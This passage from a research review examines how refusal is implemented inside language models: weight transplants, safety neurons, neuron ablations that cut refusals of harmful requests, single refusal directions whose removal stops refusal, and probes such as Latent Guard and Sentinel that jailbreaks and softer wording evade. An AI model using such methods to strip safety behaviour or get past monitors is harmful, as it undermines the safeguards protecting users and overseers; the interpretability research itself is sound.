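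Copying MLP weights also made the first recipient refuse harmless requests. Of 100 harmless requests that the donor had refused and the recipient had answered, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2. The donor's training helps explain this. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 15,000 training examples, all ending in a refusal. Training on them raised the 7B model's rate of full refusal from 8.4% to 88.8% on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of what the MLP weights carried may therefore be a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognize harm.

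### What the recipients could already do

The recipient in the first pair could already recognize and refuse many harmful requests, although Zong and colleagues call it unaligned. Zhang and colleagues report that before RealSafe training, this model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fully refused 35.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 63.6% of a set of harmful requests from real conversations. The transplant experiment kept only requests that the model had answered, so it measured how far the donor's weights extended an existing tendency to refuse.

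It is less clear whether the second recipient was a base model or an instruct model. Zong and colleagues describe the donor as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B, but name the recipient only as Llama-3.1-8B. If the recipient was the base model, the copied weights carried everything the donor had learned since pretraining, including how to follow instructions. If it was the instruct model, it had already had safety training, and the copied weights added only the donor's later fine-tuning.

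In either case, the transplant shows only what the extra training changed. Refusal may also need parts that the recipient already had, such as heads that pick out harmful words. Testing whether the trained MLP weights are necessary would require the reverse swap, putting the recipient's MLP weights in the donor, but Zong and colleagues copied weights only from donor to recipient.

A similar limit applies to an earlier experiment with individual neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B safety training, then compared each model's neuron activations before and after. They selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total. They then replaced those neurons' activations in the less safe model with the values from the safer model at every token of its reply.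 This recovered over 90% of the safer model's safety performance, as scored by a separate model. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

The neurons were therefore sufficient to make the other model safer. But the safety training could only rescale activations inside MLP layers, so any improvement had to appear there. The experiment shows that the change was concentrated in relatively few MLP neurons, but not whether training would have changed MLP layers rather than attention if it could have changed both. Chen and colleagues also found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped substantially with those most important for helpfulness, although the two kinds of training changed the shared neurons' activations in different ways. The overlap complicates the idea that refusal is separate from everything else in MLP layers.

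### Disabling one neuron in a thousand

The claim about neurons in finished models has its broadest support in work by Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. They compared each MLP neuron's average activation at the last token of harmful prompts, $P^+$, with its average on harmless ones, $P^-$:

$$\delta_u = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} n_u(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x \in P^-} n_u(x)$$

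They selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences in either direction, excluded any that were highly active on nearly every prompt, and set the activations of the remaining selected neurons to zero. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused. The base-model figures come from a separate run.

| Model | Aligned, intact | Aligned, neurons disabled | Base, intact | Base, neurons disabled |
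| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 47 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 | 4 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 | 35 | 21 |

Refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight aligned models, and by 44% and 36% in the two 3B models. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the aligned models' replies remained free of heavy repetition and their average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within one point of the original.

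Herring and colleagues also conclude that alignment training turns a structure already present in base models into a "refusal gate", but the evidence for this is weaker. Most of the base models refused so rarely that disabling neurons could hardly have reduced their refusals further. In the two largest, which refused more often, refusals dropped from 12% to 3% and from 35% to 21%. The second drop is proportionally about as large as those in the aligned 3B models.

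The structure they mean is the location of the neurons, most of which lie in the last few layers of both base and aligned models. In the aligned Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the 200 neurons that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts were in the final three layers. But so were 86.5% of those found for questions about capital cities and 82.5% of those for a grammar task, so the late location isn't specific to refusal. The individual neurons also mostly differed between the base and aligned versions, which shared only 17 of the 200 refusal neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5-3B.

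The baselines are also inconsistent. The intact, aligned Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the harmful requests in the main experiment but only 43% in a second comparison. Herring and colleagues attribute this to the smaller set of prompts they used to find neurons for the second comparison. That cannot be the reason, because no neurons were disabled in either baseline. The large drops appear in both comparisons, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

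How Herring and colleagues disabled the neurons also matters, because zeroing has known problems. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, instead sets each neuron to its average activation on harmless requests, then repeats the search to find backup neurons. Herring and colleagues did neither, and they didn't compare their neurons with an equal number of random ones. Their own summary of the work, Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, says the work doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which divide their MLP layers into parts and use only some of them for each token.

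It is also uncertain how harmful the models' replies were once they stopped refusing. Herring and colleagues identified refusals by keywords. When another language model graded the replies for harmful content, scores rose by an average of 31% for Qwen models but only 6% for Llama models, even though every Llama model had lost at least 44% of its refusals. The Llama models may have replaced many of their refusals with replies that were not very harmful.

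### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found this kind of change on a large scale in Qwen3-4B. They measured refusal as a gap: the average score of words that begin refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the average score of words that begin agreement, such as "Sure". This gap corresponds to a fixed direction $d$ in the final residual stream. They then compared the model's activations on a harmful request with those on a slightly garbled copy, in which the model recognizes the harmful words less readily. Each neuron $u$ received a signed importance:

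$$I_u = (d \cdot w_u)\,(\tilde{n}_u - n_u)$$

The first factor measures how far the neuron's output vector $w_u$ points towards refusal, and the second is the change in its activation when the request is garbled. If a neuron's first factor is 0.5 and its activation drops from 4 to 1, its importance is −1.5, so garbling the request removes 1.5 units of the refusal this neuron supplied. The sign shows whether garbling raises or lowers the neuron's contribution to refusal, but Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by absolute size. Importance counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the gap, which may be one reason the neurons they found were concentrated in the last fifth of the network.

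From 16 harmful prompts, they selected 50 neurons out of 350,208. Disabling these reduced the gap by 64%, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, disabling the selected neurons still reduced the gap by 57%. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. By these measures, most of the refusal signal depended on the 50 neurons, and they were enough to trigger a refusal.

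The replies support a much narrower conclusion, that the model largely lost its usual way of refusing but still withheld help. Disabling the neurons changed the response format for 80% of 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases, a stock refusal such as "I'm unable to assist with that request" became a warning that the act was illegal and unethical, with no help in carrying it out. Another 96 replies were unclear, and some of these began a story or an article on the harmful theme. Only 3 replies counted as compliance, and all 3 contained disclaimers.

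This limits what we can conclude from the other neuron experiments. A drop in refusal phrases, or in the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure", may mean only that the model has stopped using stock refusal wording. Depending on its keywords, a phrase-based judge could count the new warnings as successful attacks. Herring's Llama results fit this pattern, since refusals fell sharply but harmful content rose only a little. Harmful content rose more for Qwen, which suggests that some models did start to help.

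Liu and colleagues go further and describe refusal as layered. Warnings survived after they disabled 500 neurons, and they attribute these warnings to knowledge from pretraining that flows through attention and the residual stream. But 500 neurons are only 0.14% of the total, and the residual stream also carries the output of earlier MLP layers. The surviving warnings therefore show that refusal doesn't depend on a few late neurons, but not how much it depends on the rest of the MLP layers.

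One of their results is also hard to reconcile with the low compliance figure. Disabling the same 50 neurons changed 12 of 14 refusals into what they classed as compliance on the prompts they had used to find the neurons, judging by the first 60 tokens. They don't explain why this rate is 86% when the rate on the 520 requests is below 1%. Short replies and a looser definition of compliance could account for part of the difference.

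### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Liu and colleagues ran the same procedure on other model families, where it had less effect. Disabling 50 neurons reduced the refusal gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, 39% in Llama-3.2-3B, 39% in Gemma-3-4B and 0% in Gemma-2-9B. They attribute this to design differences, with the refusal signal concentrated in a few late MLP neurons in Qwen, spread over more of the network in Llama, and protected in some Gemma models by an additional rescaling step after each component.

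To predict which models would respond, they divided the last MLP layer's contribution along $d$ by the amount along $d$ already in the residual stream before that layer. Across 13 models, this ratio accounted for about 81% of the variation in how much the gap fell. But two models with very different ratios, Llama-3.2-3B (0.62) and Gemma-3-4B (0.20), both lost 39% of the gap.

Some of the apparent difference between families comes from how the neurons were chosen. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the 50 neurons chosen by a gradient-based method cut the gap by 49%, compared with 34% for Liu's method in the same test. In Qwen3-4B, Liu's method did better than the gradient-based ones. A small effect can therefore mean the search missed the important neurons.

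It can also mean that the search examined the wrong token. Llama-3.1-8B often begins a refusal with "I can't provide", and "I can" could equally begin a helpful answer. Disabling 50 neurons chosen for their effect on "I" turned none of 16 refusals into compliance, but disabling 50 chosen for their effect on "'t" turned 14 of them. The two sets had almost no neurons in common. But disabling the neurons for all four opening tokens at once converted only 1 refusal, so the effects don't simply add together.

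The zero for Gemma-2-9B may hide a real MLP contribution. Liu and colleagues found signs that the model's earlier MLP layers write a refusal signal, which attention then cancels before the reply begins. The additional rescaling also makes the simple product $d \cdot w_u$ unreliable in this family. Frank's interventions on attention heads also had hardly any effect on refusals in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, so neither approach has worked well on this generation of Gemma.

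### Where training changed the weights

If safety training stores refusal mainly in MLP weights, we might expect it to change the neurons that produce refusals. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's weights before and after post-training. Every change above their threshold was in attention, and none was in the 50 refusal neurons. The base model already leaned slightly towards refusal, with a gap of about 4, and post-training raised the gap to about 16. They infer that post-training changed attention so that it routes a harm signal through neurons that pretraining had already created.

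This is hard to reconcile with the transplants, in which MLP weights carried most of the change. The two results may still be compatible, because the size of a weight change doesn't determine the size of its effect. A model of this design has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, and many small changes below the threshold could add up to a large change. Zong and colleagues also studied later safety training on a model that could already refuse, whereas Liu and colleagues compared a base model with a finished assistant.

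Zhou's experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat is closer to Liu's comparison but suggests the opposite. Putting the base model's attention weights back into the aligned model left it about as safe as before, so the changes that training made to attention can't have been essential to that model's safety. Transplanting weights between the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B would test whether Qwen differs. If Liu and colleagues are right about that model, copying its attention weights should restore more refusal than copying its MLP weights, whereas Zong and colleagues found the reverse in both of their model pairs.

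## The case that attention recognizes harm and MLP layers write the refusal

The evidence for attention heads and MLP layers may reflect two stages of one process. On this view, attention moves information about a request's harmfulness to the position where the reply begins, and MLP layers then use it to make words such as "Sorry" more likely. If safety training mainly strengthens the second stage, that would explain why Llama-2-7b-chat stayed about as safe when given its base model's attention weights, and why transplanted MLP weights restored more refusals than transplanted attention weights.

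Weng and colleagues ran the broadest test of this view. They compared 18 pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure.

### Measuring recognition and writing

To measure harmfulness recognition, they trained a linear probe on the update $u_\ell$ that each attention or MLP layer adds to the residual stream:

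$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot u_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The parameters $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each probe was trained on 70 pairs and tested on the other 30. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An update may only repeat what the residual stream already contained. Weng and colleagues therefore also measured how much easier the prompts became to separate once each update was added:

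$$\delta^A_\ell = \text{AUC}[x^{\text{attn}}_\ell] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell] \qquad\qquad \delta^M_\ell = \text{AUC}[x_{\ell+1}] - \text{AUC}[x^{\text{attn}}_\ell]$$

To measure refusal, they took the residual stream $h$ at any depth and converted it into token scores $z(h)$ as if it were the final one. The Refusal Evidence Score (RES) compares a set $R$ of eight refusal tokens, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", with a set $C$ of eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Here":

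$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

The Refusal Writing Score (RWS) is the change in this quantity when a component adds its update:

$$\text{RWS}^A_\ell = \text{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell) - \text{RES}(x_\ell) \qquad\qquad \text{RWS}^M_\ell = \text{RES}(x_{\ell+1}) - \text{RES}(x^{\text{attn}}_\ell)$$

$\Delta\text{RWS}$ is a component's average RWS on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones, so a component that pushes every reply equally towards refusal has a $\Delta\text{RWS}$ of zero.

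Suppose one set contains only the token "Sorry" and the other only "Sure". RES is then the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure". The table shows one harmful and one harmless request passing through a single layer.

| Point in the layer | Harmful: "Sorry", "Sure" | RES | Harmless: "Sorry", "Sure" | RES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before attention | 2, 3 | −1 | 2, 3 | −1 |
| After attention | 2.5, 3 | −0.5 | 2, 3 | −1 |
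| After the MLP | 5, 2 | 3 | 2.5, 3 | −0.5 |

Attention raises RES by 0.5 on the harmful request and does not change it on the harmless one, a gap of 0.5. The MLP raises RES by 3.5 on the harmful request and by 0.5 on the harmless one, a gap of 3. Adding up the gaps over all layers, separately for attention and for the MLPs, gives the net writing of each.

### What the 18 pairs showed

On average across layers, harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models. The difference was largest in early layers. Early attention updates also made the prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, while MLP updates barely changed the separation or slightly reduced it.

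Some of this advantage follows from the transformer's design. Weng and colleagues measured the aligned models at the end of the chat template, where the token is the same for every request, so the MLP layers there can only process what attention has brought in. MLP layers at earlier tokens, such as "bomb", may have helped compute the information that attention carried there. The probes therefore show how information about harm reaches the position where the reply starts, but not which component first identified the harm.

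Refusal writing had the opposite pattern. Net MLP writing exceeded net attention writing in all 18 aligned models. Net MLP writing was also higher in the aligned model than in the base model in all 18 pairs, while attention writing was higher in only 12. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23% of positive MLP writing in base models and 64% in aligned ones.

Attention can have more effect on refusal than its low net score suggests. In the aligned models, its negative writing was 1.2 times its positive writing, so large contributions in both directions mostly cancelled. For MLP layers, the ratio was 0.32. Some of attention's negative writing could come from heads that push against refusal, like those Yin and colleagues found in reasoning models.

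The prompts also differed between base and aligned models, which complicates the comparison. Weng and colleagues measured base models at the end of the bare request, where a base model might extend the request instead of answering it. When they repeated the test on six model pairs with identical text and the same measuring position, MLP writing still increased in all six, though by very different amounts (from 1.1 to 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.7 to 1.1 in Qwen3.5-9B). The share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs and fell in the other four. Training seems to strengthen MLP writing, but the shift towards late layers may be due in large part to the prompt format.

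Stronger MLP writing also doesn't mean that training changed the MLP weights, since an unchanged MLP layer will write more if attention sends it a stronger signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, MLP writing on identical prompts tripled from 4.9 to 14.7, but Liu and colleagues found that in this model, every weight change above their threshold was in attention.

Harm was about as readable before post-training as after, which supports the claim that safety training doesn't have to teach the model to recognize harm from scratch. But it may still change how the model uses what it recognizes. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory study of an open model, extracted harmfulness directions at different stages of training and added them to the aligned model. Directions from late in pretraining had the expected effects, though modest ones, while those from post-training worked much better.

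### Reasoning models and the start of the answer

Weng and colleagues repeated the measurements in six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models at points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the chain of thought, and again just before the first word of the answer. Harm was readable at every point, though less clearly during the reasoning. The MLP layers wrote refusal only weakly until just before the answer, when their median rose to 16.8. With reasoning turned off, the MLP median at that point was 13.9, compared with −1.5 for attention.

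The timing was the same with three other sets of refusal and compliance tokens, but every set consisted of words that appear at the start of replies. "Sorry" is an unlikely next word in the middle of a chain of thought, even if the model is going to refuse. The jump therefore shows when the model starts to favor refusal words, which could be long after its refusal has become predictable. Yin and colleagues' probe, which doesn't rely on such words, gave high refusal scores through most of the reasoning, although it may have partly detected harm.

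### Patching attention and restoring MLP layers

The measurements so far are correlational. The causal evidence comes from the double intervention described earlier. Weng and colleagues patched in selected attention updates from the paired request, then also restored selected later MLP updates, both only at the position where the reply starts.

Let $S$ be the RES at the end of the network in the unaltered run, $S_P$ its value after attention is patched, and $S_{P+D}$ its value after the MLP updates are also restored. The share of attention's effect that the restoration removes is

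$$\frac{S_P - S_{P+D}}{S_P - S}$$

If patching attention raises the score from −4 to 6 and restoring the MLP updates lowers it to −1, the restoration removes 7 of the 10 units that patching added, or 70%. The table gives the results with reasoning turned off. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused when unaltered, with attention patched from harmful requests, and with the MLP updates also restored.

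| Model | Effect removed, harmful into harmless | Effect removed, harmless into harmful | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | no reliable effect to remove | 11, 24, 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 11, 39, 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | 29, 29, 31 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 87% | 14, 58, 16 |

In three of the four models, most of attention's measured effect passed through the selected MLP layers, and restoring those layers undid most of the extra refusals. Qwen3.5-9B was a clear exception. The evidence is also weak for models that have just finished reasoning. In all three models tested at that point, patching attention changed the number of refused harmless requests by no more than two, so there was almost no change in behavior to attribute to the MLP layers.

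Restoring any later component might undo part of an earlier change, so as a control, Weng and colleagues restored either the MLP updates or the attention updates in the same later layers, using requests they had not used to choose the layers. Restoring MLP updates removed 27% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 79% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Gemma-4-12B. Restoring attention updates removed 19% in Gemma but increased the effect by 15% in Llama and 35% in Qwen, which suggests that later attention layers had been partly counteracting the patch. This is good evidence that MLP layers have a special role in these three models.

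A second control, which restored randomly chosen MLP layers, gives less support to the specific choice of layers. In Gemma, restoring the random layers removed 74% and 84% of the effect in the two directions, almost as much as restoring the selected ones. In Llama, it removed 49%, compared with 64% for the selected layers, but three of the five random layers were also among the selected five. Weng and colleagues drew only one random set per model.

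None of the selected layers in these three models was in the last quarter of the network, where the measured writing of refusal was strongest. The random set for Qwen3-8B consisted of three of its last four layers, and restoring them removed only about 30% of the effect. This doesn't prove that late MLP layers matter less, because restoring a middle layer also changes the input to every layer after it. But the causal evidence is mainly about middle MLP layers, so it cannot confirm that the late ones write most of the refusal.

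### Refusal words and the refusal direction

RES depends on the logit lens, which converts an intermediate residual stream into token scores using the step the model normally applies only at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favors some tokens over others until the very end of the network. In more than half of the layers of two models it examined, the lens most often predicted the token the model had just read. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also describes the lens's top predictions from early layers as hard to trust.

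Weng's measure therefore favors late layers. If a late MLP layer converts an early head's harm signal into a preference for "Sorry", the measure gives the MLP layer all the credit, as in the toy model. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), a study of instructed dishonesty, found a similar pattern. Attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False", although the study concludes that the processing behind the lie more likely happens there.

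In that study, however, the late contributions came from attention. Reading through output tokens favors late layers of both attention and MLP, so this bias alone doesn't explain why MLP layers score higher than attention. It also doesn't easily explain why MLP writing grows after training, since Weng and colleagues applied the same measure to both models in each pair.

Controls by Weng and colleagues rule out some other explanations. To test whether MLP layers simply have large effects on all tokens, they compared positive writing for the refusal and compliance sets with that for 16 pairs of randomly chosen sets. In the aligned models, MLP writing was 4.2 times as strong for the real sets as for the random ones, while attention writing was 1.6 times as strong. They also built three other measures for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two of them from words that appeared in each model's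 own refusals and answers. Across the original and new measures, MLP writing exceeded attention writing in 11 of 12 comparisons. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular list of words, but all the controls still measure refusal through output tokens.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, read refusal differently and reached a different result. For four models, they took the refusal direction $r^*$ from the residual stream near the middle of the network and measured each earlier component's contribution to it:

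$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r^*}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}$$

Here $r_c$ is component $c$'s average output on harmful prompts minus its average output on harmless ones. A component with an $\alpha_c$ of 0.2 supplies a fifth of the direction. In all four models, the largest individual contributions came from attention. MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers, and two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B opposed refusal.

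This measure has the opposite bias because it stops near the middle of the network, which excludes late MLP layers. The two results are compatible if attention supplies much of the refusal direction by mid-depth and MLP layers later turn it into refusal words. Attention would then do more than recognize harm, because removing the refusal direction weakens refusal. A component that adds to this direction therefore also writes refusal, even if it has little direct effect on the score of "Sorry".

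Chu and colleagues also attribute some of the writing of the refusal to attention, through the refusal heads described earlier. They averaged their measurements over the whole reply, whereas Weng and colleagues looked only at its start, so attention may contribute more to writing the refusal after the reply has begun.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The two-stage view requires that a model can represent harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence for this with the two directions described earlier, one from the end of the instruction and one from the end of the chat template. They looked at these positions because models often stopped refusing harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

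Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, using harmful requests as well as harmless ones. For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", but either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Declining to help is no obvious reason to deny that a bomb could cause harm, so the refusal direction may promote negative words more than a decision to withhold help. When a reader raised a similar objection, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction mostly carries the signal for producing refusal tokens, and that its effect may be shallower than a true refusal.

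*HARC* computed a harm direction and a refusal direction in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found them most alike around layer 12 of 32 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. It found a similar pattern in five model families. This is consistent with the model detecting harm first and forming a distinct refusal signal in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues also claim that a model's recognition of harm is more robust than its refusals. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusal) reduced the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

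*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that the harm signal is much less robust to softer wording. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. On the 344 requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer version, its harm signal fell by 3.8 times the signal's standard deviation on harmless prompts, and its refusal signal fell too. Two automated graders both found a harmful answer to 86% of these requests, so the softer wording had not made them harmless. Karne's version of Latent Guard, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered.

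So one signal can be present without the other, but in ordinary use they often fail together. Karne's results also suggest that a harmfulness probe may partly detect explicit wording. Weng's probes may do the same, because the harmful requests in their pairs could often be recognized by a few explicit words.

### Sentinel

Weng and colleagues turned the two stages into a diagnostic tool, Sentinel, which gives every prompt two scores before the model starts its reply. The perception score $P$ averages the harmfulness probes' outputs over selected attention layers, after putting them on a common scale. The decision score $D$ averages the refusal writing of selected MLP layers:

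$$D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}_D|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_D} \text{RWS}^M_\ell$$

Ordinary harmless requests scored low on both $P$ and $D$, and harmful requests that the model refused scored high on both. Jailbreaks that disguise a request as another task, such as completing code, had the lowest $P$ and a fairly low $D$, so the model appeared not to recognize the harm. Two other kinds of jailbreak had a higher $P$ but still a weak $D$, which suggests the model recognized some harm but this did not lead it to refuse. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher $P$ than similar ones they answered, and usually higher $D$.

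For PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a request, Weng and colleagues found partial harm recognition and weak refusal writing. *HARC* reports the reverse, a suppressed harm signal and an active refusal signal. These diagnoses may depend on how one reads the signals.

The layers Weng and colleagues selected don't always follow the order of recognition first and writing second. Their rule normally picks MLP layers that come after the attention layers where harm is most readable, so that order is built into the method. In Qwen3-14B, harm was most readable in the last two attention layers, which left too few later MLP layers for the rule to work.

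They also used Sentinel to correct failures. A classifier uses the layer-by-layer values behind $P$ and $D$ to determine whether the prompt gets a reminder about safety, a reminder about helpfulness, both, or neither. The table gives average error rates for eight models, in percent.

| Method | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests still refused | Average |
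| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reminder | 96.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 61.6 |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68.2 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 42.7 |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6 | 1.1 | 92.5 | 40.1 |
| Sentinel, recognition only | 39.9 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 38.1 |
| Sentinel, writing only | 37.2 | 0.3 | 67.5 | 35.0 |
| Sentinel, both | 35.2 | 0.1 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

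The error rates without a reminder are so high because Weng and colleagues chose jailbreaks that had already worked on each model and harmless requests that it had already refused. The table shows how many of these known failures each method corrects, not how often it would fail in ordinary use. Because the jailbreaks came from an existing collection, the table also doesn't show how Sentinel would perform against attackers who knew about it.

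Sentinel had the lowest average error, and both signals together worked better than either alone. But much of this benefit came from the layer-by-layer values. When the classifier received only a single average for each stage, the error was 39.3% with both, 41.4% with writing alone and 43.0% with recognition alone. Using both reduced the error by a median of only 0.6 percentage points compared with each model's better single score.

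## The case that refusal belongs to no single type of component

The two-stage view still assigns attention and MLP layers separate roles. Other researchers describe refusal as a signal in the residual stream that many components of both types write and many later ones read. If they are right, refusal has no single location. Suppose twenty components each added 0.15 units to the toy model's refusal axis. The total would still be 3, but zeroing any one of them would leave 2.85, far above the threshold of 1, so tests on single components would miss all twenty.

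### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful prompts $D^+$ and a set of harmless prompts $D^-$, and took the difference:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position after the instruction. Each combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. To remove the direction, they subtracted the part along $r$ from every residual stream vector. For example, if $r$ points along the first axis, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

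Removing the direction from 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it had little effect on most measures of general ability.

The experiment shows that refusal depends on a direction in the residual stream, but not which components write along it, so the result favors neither attention nor MLP layers. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so removing a direction from it everywhere has the same effect as preventing every component from writing along that direction.

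The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. Their method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it can't separate harm from refusal when the model refuses the harmful prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. This comparison isolates refusal better, although the refused prompts are probably still more harmful on average.

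### More than one direction

Other directions can control refusal too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Adding such a direction should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. Removing the directions they found lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 40% less than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

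They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ whose mixtures all control refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Such a set is a cone containing infinitely many refusal directions. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because a negative weight would reduce refusal. Perpendicular directions may still depend on each other, since removing one in an early layer can change how much later layers write along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that removing one direction leave the other unaffected across layers, and found several directions that met this stricter condition.

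A gradient search finds directions that can control refusal, which may include some that the model never uses by itself. The search also used example replies that researchers had produced by adding or removing the difference-in-means direction, so the new directions were partly trained to reproduce the effects of the old one. The cones show that the single direction is not unique, but they don't show how many directions a model uses when it refuses normally.

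Directions computed from ordinary prompts are better evidence on that point. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. Directions for incomplete questions, for instance, produced short expressions of confusion. However, at the strengths used in the main comparison, the models refused nearly everything, so refusal rates could differ little between directions.

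The differences were larger when the directions were removed. On a pool of refused prompts from all the groups, removing any single group's direction turned at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals into other replies. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the groups turned 81.1% into other replies, and it also worked better than removing any single group's direction in Llama-3-8B (69.5%) and Qwen-7B-Chat (87.1%).

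Geometry may explain this. If 11 directions of equal length have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of only 0.74 with their average, and removing one leaves 45% of the signal along that average. Mixing the groups cancels much of what is specific to each and keeps what they share. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction suppressed most refusals of unsafe requests, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for Gemma.

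### Safety training leaves no separate region in the weights

A distinct direction in the residual stream doesn't imply that a distinct part of the weights produces it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They extracted the main directions of the change that alignment training made to each weight matrix, then did the same for the change from training a base model only on safe replies.

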